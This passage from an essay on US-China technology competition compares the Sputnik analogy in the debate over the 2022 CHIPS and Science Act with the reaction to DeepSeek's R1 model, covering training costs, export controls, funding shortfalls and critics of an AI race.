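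Young relied on Sputnik more than any other senator, mainly in the spring of 2021. At a Senate hearing that April, he said "I believe we are starting another Sputnik moment right here", according to News Now Warsaw's *Senator Todd Young talks spaces, Endless Frontier Act*. He was referring to China's investment in new technologies. He said the $140 billion, in today's dollars, that the government had spent to reach the Moon had led to hundreds of new industries. In June, after the Senate had passed a version of the bill, he told a Republican policy group that the country had answered Sputnik "by standing up NASA" and so created the aerospace industry, according to the Ripon Society's *Young Leads Effort to Strengthen America's Competitive Advantage Around the World*. But American companies were already building aircraft and missiles on a large scale before NASA existed, and the agency gave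 that industry a great deal of new work.

Warner instead applied the comparison to 5G mobile networks. Breaking Defense's *Should US Pay Semiconductor Makers To Compete Vs. China* (2020) reports that at an event in July 2020 he likened the American position to a Sputnik moment, since China had taken the lead in making the equipment and had "flooded the zones" in the bodies that write the technical standards. The comparison is fairly precise, because it names a technology in which the United States had fallen behind. But his bill was for chips, where American companies still had nearly half of the world market.

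Otherwise Sputnik seems to have been a minor theme. Senator Todd Young (2020) argued for his bill on the Senate floor in June 2020 by citing the space race, but not Sputnik, and Vannevar Bush, the wartime science adviser whose 1945 report gave the bill its name. He added that "We are not in a 20th Century cold war." On the day the Senate passed the final Act, Young's prepared speech dealt with the chip shortage, foreign suppliers and China's plans for AI. Schumer's speech that day, in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), cited Bush's report and the Moon landing but did not mention Sputnik.

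### The replies

Young's colleagues at the April hearing mostly agreed that China was a serious competitor but disagreed about how to respond. *Senators Pump Brakes on Endless Frontier Act* (Ambrose, 2021) reports that Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, warned against "copying [China's] strategy" and said the United States would not win simply by spending more money. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair, supported more research but did not want a planned economy. At another hearing that week, the Republican John Barrasso said the bill would create a "wasteful rivalry" between the NSF and the Department of Energy.

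The Republican Mike Lee asked at what point more federal research money would do harm, for instance by displacing private spending. Kelvin Droegemeier, who had been Donald Trump's science adviser, answered that the United States had no framework for working this out. Young's appeal to the Apollo programme does not answer Lee's question. Even if Apollo paid for itself many times over, that is little evidence of whether the NSF should receive $100 billion or half as much.

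China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected the comparison. Its *Sputnik moment figment of imagination* (2021) pointed out that the Senate had voted 86–11 to take up the bill two days after a Chinese rover landed on Mars. But the Senate had already been working on the bill for a year, and the United States had been landing spacecraft on Mars since 1976.

In the House in July 2022, opponents of the bill focused on cost. The Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, called it "corporate welfare" (Good Morning America, 2022). Guy Reschenthaler, a Pennsylvania Republican, objected to subsidising one industry during high inflation and cited an *Economist* article suggesting that the chip boom was already ending. Michael Burgess of Texas added that new factories would open too late to relieve the shortage. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, replied that every industry depends on chips (*Providing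 for Consideration of Senate Amendment to House Amendment to Senate Amendment*, Congressional Record, 2022). The fall in world chip sales in 2023 supported Reschenthaler and Burgess's argument about the shortage, but they said less about where the chips came from.

### Why chips were a different kind of problem

American chipmaking declined over three decades, not in a single day like the launch of Sputnik. Senator Mark Warner said in *Warner Welcomes Senate Action on Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2021) that the United States made 12 percent of the world's chips, down from 37 percent in 1990. He said a new factory cost 25 to 50 percent more to build in America than abroad, largely because other governments offered more generous incentives. American chip companies still led the world, he said, but they had lost much of the manufacturing.

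Much of that work had gone to friendly places. Senator Todd Young's *Young Statement on Passage of China Competitiveness Legislation* (2022) says that foreign factories made 90 percent of the chips in American military technology, most of them in South Korea and Taiwan. The main danger was that China might invade or blockade Taiwan and cut off the supply. In *Semiconductors* (2022), Cornyn told the Senate that the United States made none of the most advanced chips. That was a serious weakness, but unlike the Soviet Union in 1957, China had not demonstrated any new ability.

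The remedy differs as well. A country that has fallen behind in a technology may need more research, while a country that depends on a vulnerable supplier needs a second source, even if the new factories only repeat what Taiwan already does. The chip shortage of 2021 was a third problem. Carmakers expected to lose $110 billion in sales that year because they could not get enough chips, and General Motors twice stopped production at its plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in 2022. The shortage helped win support for the bill, but chip factories take years to build, so new ones could not relieve it quickly. Cornyn has said that Trump's secretaries of state and commerce were already raising the supply problem before the pandemic.

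### The money for chips

The Senate passed the Act by 64 votes to 33, and 24 Republicans joined the Democrats to pass it in the House. Joe Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. According to *CHIPS and Science Act* (2022), a summary by the telecommunications union CWA, the Act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. About $39 billion of the $52.7 billion was for manufacturing incentives.

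The Biden administration signed final awards totaling more than $30 billion before it left office in January 2025, to companies including Intel, Micron, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. It aimed to make 20 percent of the world's most advanced chips in the United States by 2030, up from zero. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. Trump asked Congress to abolish the Act in March 2025, but Congress instead raised the Act's tax credit to 35 percent that July.

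In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Neither party had proposed anything like this in 2022, and it went well beyond what Cantwell and Wicker had feared a year earlier. Cornyn, who co-wrote the Act, calls it a success in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (2026), now mainly because it helps the country compete in AI. The law has clearly helped bring factories to the United States, but it is harder to say how many companies would have built there anyway because of the size of the tax credit, tariffs or customers' worries about Taiwan.

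### The money for science

The Act funded the chip subsidies directly, but for science it mostly authorized spending up to stated amounts. Congress then had to provide the money in separate appropriations. The Senate Commerce Committee put the authorized total at nearly $250 billion over five years and called it the largest five-year research budget in American history, although much of that money had not been appropriated.

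The NSF's share was $81 billion for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The table compares the first four years with what Congress then appropriated, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

The shortfall over the four years was about $25 billion. In 2026 the NSF received half of the authorized amount and, even without adjusting for inflation, slightly less than in 2022, before the Act. Cantwell had seen this risk, reminding the April 2021 hearing that the NSF's budget had never caught up with the much more modest levels in the America COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010.

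Spending caps contributed to the shortfall. In June 2023 Congress and Biden settled a dispute over the federal debt limit by capping annual spending for the next two years, much as Congress and Obama had done in 2011. The NSF's largest budget increase under the Act was about 12 percent, in the first year, whereas the first budget after Sputnik had more than tripled the agency's funding.

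## DeepSeek in January 2025 and the argument since

Sputnik was a minor theme in the debate over the CHIPS and Science Act, but in the last week of January 2025 investors, senators and columnists were all talking about it in response to DeepSeek. Few Americans had heard of the company, which was based in Hangzhou and had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund.

DeepSeek published a general-purpose language model, V3, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. The engineers began with V3's base model, set it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct final answers. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early version's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this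 training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and use them freely, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not release the training data.

Goodrich (2025) recalls in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* that the Western press took nearly a week to notice DeepSeek R1. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The next morning, before American markets opened, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was likely to lose about $350 billion in value. It lost almost $600 billion, or 17 percent, that day. DeepSeek's free app had already reached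 the top of the App Store charts, so Andreessen probably did more to name the alarm than to cause it.

### The $5.6 million figure

The $5.576 million cost of training V3, the figure that alarmed investors, had been public for a month. DeepSeek had published it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company had run 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months, and it assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. In September 2025 it published the same calculation for R1 in documents accompanying a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

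| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, the early version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Some headlines in September gave R1's cost as $294,000, which covers only the last three stages. Even the full $5.87 million covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek wrote that its V3 figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, and the total also leaves out staff and the purchase of the company's own chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS, interviewed in Michigan Public's *DeepSeek*, compared this accounting to pricing a new drug by the one clinical trial that worked. Goodrich cites outside estimates closer to $100 million, which include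 engineering and other accumulated costs.

The narrow figure is nevertheless believable. Technology executive Neal Khosla accused DeepSeek of faking its costs as "economic warfare", but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers combined known methods very well, but the usual relation between computing power and performance still held. The saving still seems large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the company's foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million, though CTV News notes that OpenAI has never published detailed figures.

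### Chips and export controls

The low cost was surprising partly because the United States had been trying to keep the best chips out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia then designed the H800, a slightly weaker chip that it could legally sell in China until the administration banned it too in October 2023. DeepSeek bought H800s during that year and already had about 10,000 A100s acquired before the 2022 ban.

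Marina Zhang, a scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, told NPR that DeepSeek's success showed the blockade had not worked so far. Allen replied that the chips dated from a badly designed first round of controls and that later rounds would be more effective. Allen's account fits the dates better. DeepSeek's success with legally bought chips is little evidence of how it would do without them, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called access to chips the company's biggest problem. DeepSeek's papers may also give an incomplete account of its chips. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban, which Nvidia disputed.

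### R1 beside Sputnik

Sputnik 1 was the first satellite, but R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025), called R1's release "a Buran moment", after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. The comparison fits the order of events but understates R1's influence. Buran flew once, without a crew, and had no lasting effect, whereas people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

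The Soviet state built Sputnik and launched it on a military missile, whereas DeepSeek was a private company. Goodrich finds no strong ties between DeepSeek and the government, although Liang met China's premier on the day of R1's release. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan thinks the government probably coordinated R1 with three other Chinese models that appeared around the same time, but offers no evidence beyond the timing.

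In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the commentator Fareed Zakaria calls the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik", partly because DeepSeek is privately owned. He argues that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek had shown that an ordinary Chinese company could compete cheaply in the most important technology of the future. His argument is persuasive about industry, but it leaves out the military threat that made Sputnik frightening.

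Sputnik and DeepSeek differ most in secrecy. Americans overrated Soviet missiles because they could not see the missiles' defects, but DeepSeek published its model and much of its method. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. American companies could therefore adopt the same techniques and run them on more and better chips. DeepSeek also depended on American hardware to train R1, whereas Soviet rocket engineers had not relied on American industry.

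The public had an excuse for its shock in 1957, because the CIA's forecasts of a Soviet satellite were secret. The V3 report was publicly available in December 2024, so the investors and journalists who were surprised in January either had not read it or had not seen what it implied.

In 1957 politicians and the press feared that the United States was spending too little, and the *New York Times* mentioned Sputnik in 279 articles that October, according to The Spectator Australia's *Should the West be worried about DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’?* (2025). In 2025, by contrast, shareholders feared that American companies were spending too much, because cheaper training might reduce the demand for chips. Atalan and Goodrich both expected that demand to hold up. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025, well above its level before its shares fell in January.

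In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts saw no turning point. He argued that if AI performance keeps improving with computing power, China cannot overtake the United States until it makes better chips. He described two ways China might still do so without them. Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain, or Chinese companies might use cheap models across the economy so effectively that Americans slowly realised they had chosen the wrong path. The second would be too gradual to call a "moment", but it is closer to how China gained ground in solar panels and high-speed rail.

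The essayist Kenan Malik argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025) that the analogy "reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". He wrote that if an American university had built R1, people would have admired it without the global tumult. That is probably true of the politicians and columnists but less true of the market, since a cheap model from Stanford would also have given Nvidia's shareholders a reason to sell. Malik thought that R1's real effect was on the economics of AI.

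Historians of the Cold War have found the older rivalry useful mainly as a contrast. In CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, which concerns technological competition in general, the Princeton historian Michael Gordin suggests that seeing how the early Soviet-American contest differed from the present "illustrates what is distinctive about the problem". DeepSeek, for example, relied on the same supply chains and published research as its American rivals.

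### What Washington did

Bhide (2025) reports that Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industries and said they should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Within days Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling this AI's "Sputnik moment". He had not mentioned Sputnik when the Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act. He already had a programme to promote, because the previous spring he, Todd Young and two other senators had called for $32 billion a year in emergency spending on non-military AI, money that Congress never provided.

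Much of the administration's later work on AI was also under way before the alarm over DeepSeek. On 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI. Two days later he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, which they published in July 2025. It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and tighter enforcement of export controls. Trump's advisers wrote in the introduction that the United States had to win the AI race just as it had won the space race. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in two smaller parts of the plan, which encouraged American open-weight models and directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship.

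In November 2025 Trump used a different precedent. His order creating the Genesis Mission called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The order had many objectives and provided no money of its own, whereas the Manhattan Project had one secret objective and nearly unlimited money. In 2024, before R1 was released, a congressional commission on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as humans.

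The economist Alex Tabarrok contrasts the US responses to the two events in *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, on Marginal Revolution. Congress sharply raised the National Science Foundation's budget after Sputnik, but after DeepSeek, Trump proposed cutting it by 56 percent and cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, by nearly 40 percent. Tabarrok calls this "defensiveness and retreat" and says attacks on universities and new obstacles for foreign scientists made it worse.

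The contrast is real, but Tabarrok compares laws that Congress passed in 1958 with a budget that Congress later rejected. Congress trimmed the foundation's funding only slightly for 2026 and refused the cut to medical research. Tabarrok also acknowledges that the largest technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on R&D, more than the whole federal government does. American spending on AI has boomed since R1, but very little of the increase came from Congress.

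The United States alternately tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. After R1, members of both parties asked for restrictions on the H20, the best chip Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence. The administration imposed them in April 2025 and relented that summer. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese laboratories had also been using chips abroad that they could not import. In November 2026 a new rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

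### Chinese replies and critics of the race

Chinese state media first treated R1 as a triumph. According to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), the news agency Xinhua said in February 2025 that R1 had come "out of nowhere" and put China in the lead. By the summer of 2026, state outlets were asking Westerners to drop the Sputnik comparison. In a column for Xinhua, *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, Shao (2026) called it a "grudging compliment" that encourages zero-sum thinking, and argued that American strength in basic research and Chinese strength in manufacturing complement each other. In July the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), which traces the "DeepSeek moment" to an ancient Chinese preference for harmony and contrasts it with Cold War rivalry.

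These columns deserve some skepticism, because China would benefit if the United States relaxed its controls. They are also inconsistent. Two weeks earlier, the same newspaper's website had carried *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (People's Daily, 2026), a Global Times article which said that "DeepSeek moment" "borrows from that same logic" as "Sputnik moment". The July article lists hypersonic systems among China's recent breakthroughs, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that China's research serves civilian life. Shao's point about interdependence is stronger, and Atalan, writing from Washington, had made it in 2025.

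Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder object to the idea of an AI race. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, and found that each group drew a different lesson from the same Nvidia chip. American officials saw a leak in the export controls, while Xinhua saw proof that the controls had failed. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still relied on Nvidia's software. Liu and Widder argue that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. Their best example is export controls. Washington limited China to weaker chips, a Chinese company did well with them, and American officials concluded that they needed more controls.

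This describes the politics well, but it does not show that the competition is imaginary. Companies in both countries are trying to outdo each other, and tests can measure, if imperfectly, who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a race is possible but argue against running it. The United States might lose, fear of a sudden shift in power could lead to war, and competitors could neglect safety, causing humanity to lose control of AI more intelligent than people. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. They also judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If the three are right, the United States could start the race it fears, much as belief in a missile gap fed the American build-up around 1960. Trump took the opposite view in September 2026, writing "WHOEVER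 WINS AI, WINS!", though he and Xi Jinping opened talks on AI the same month.

Nearly two years after R1, China has not overtaken the United States. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, roughly matching the gap of three to six months that Goodrich estimated in February 2025. Chinese companies have kept pace with their American rivals' rapid progress despite having fewer good chips, and they compete heavily on price. The Global Times article from June described a Chinese model that ranked second in the world at coding and cost a fraction as much as the American leader. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese companies' interest in other kinds of progress to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Such progress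 is closer to the slow route Roberts described than to a satellite launch.
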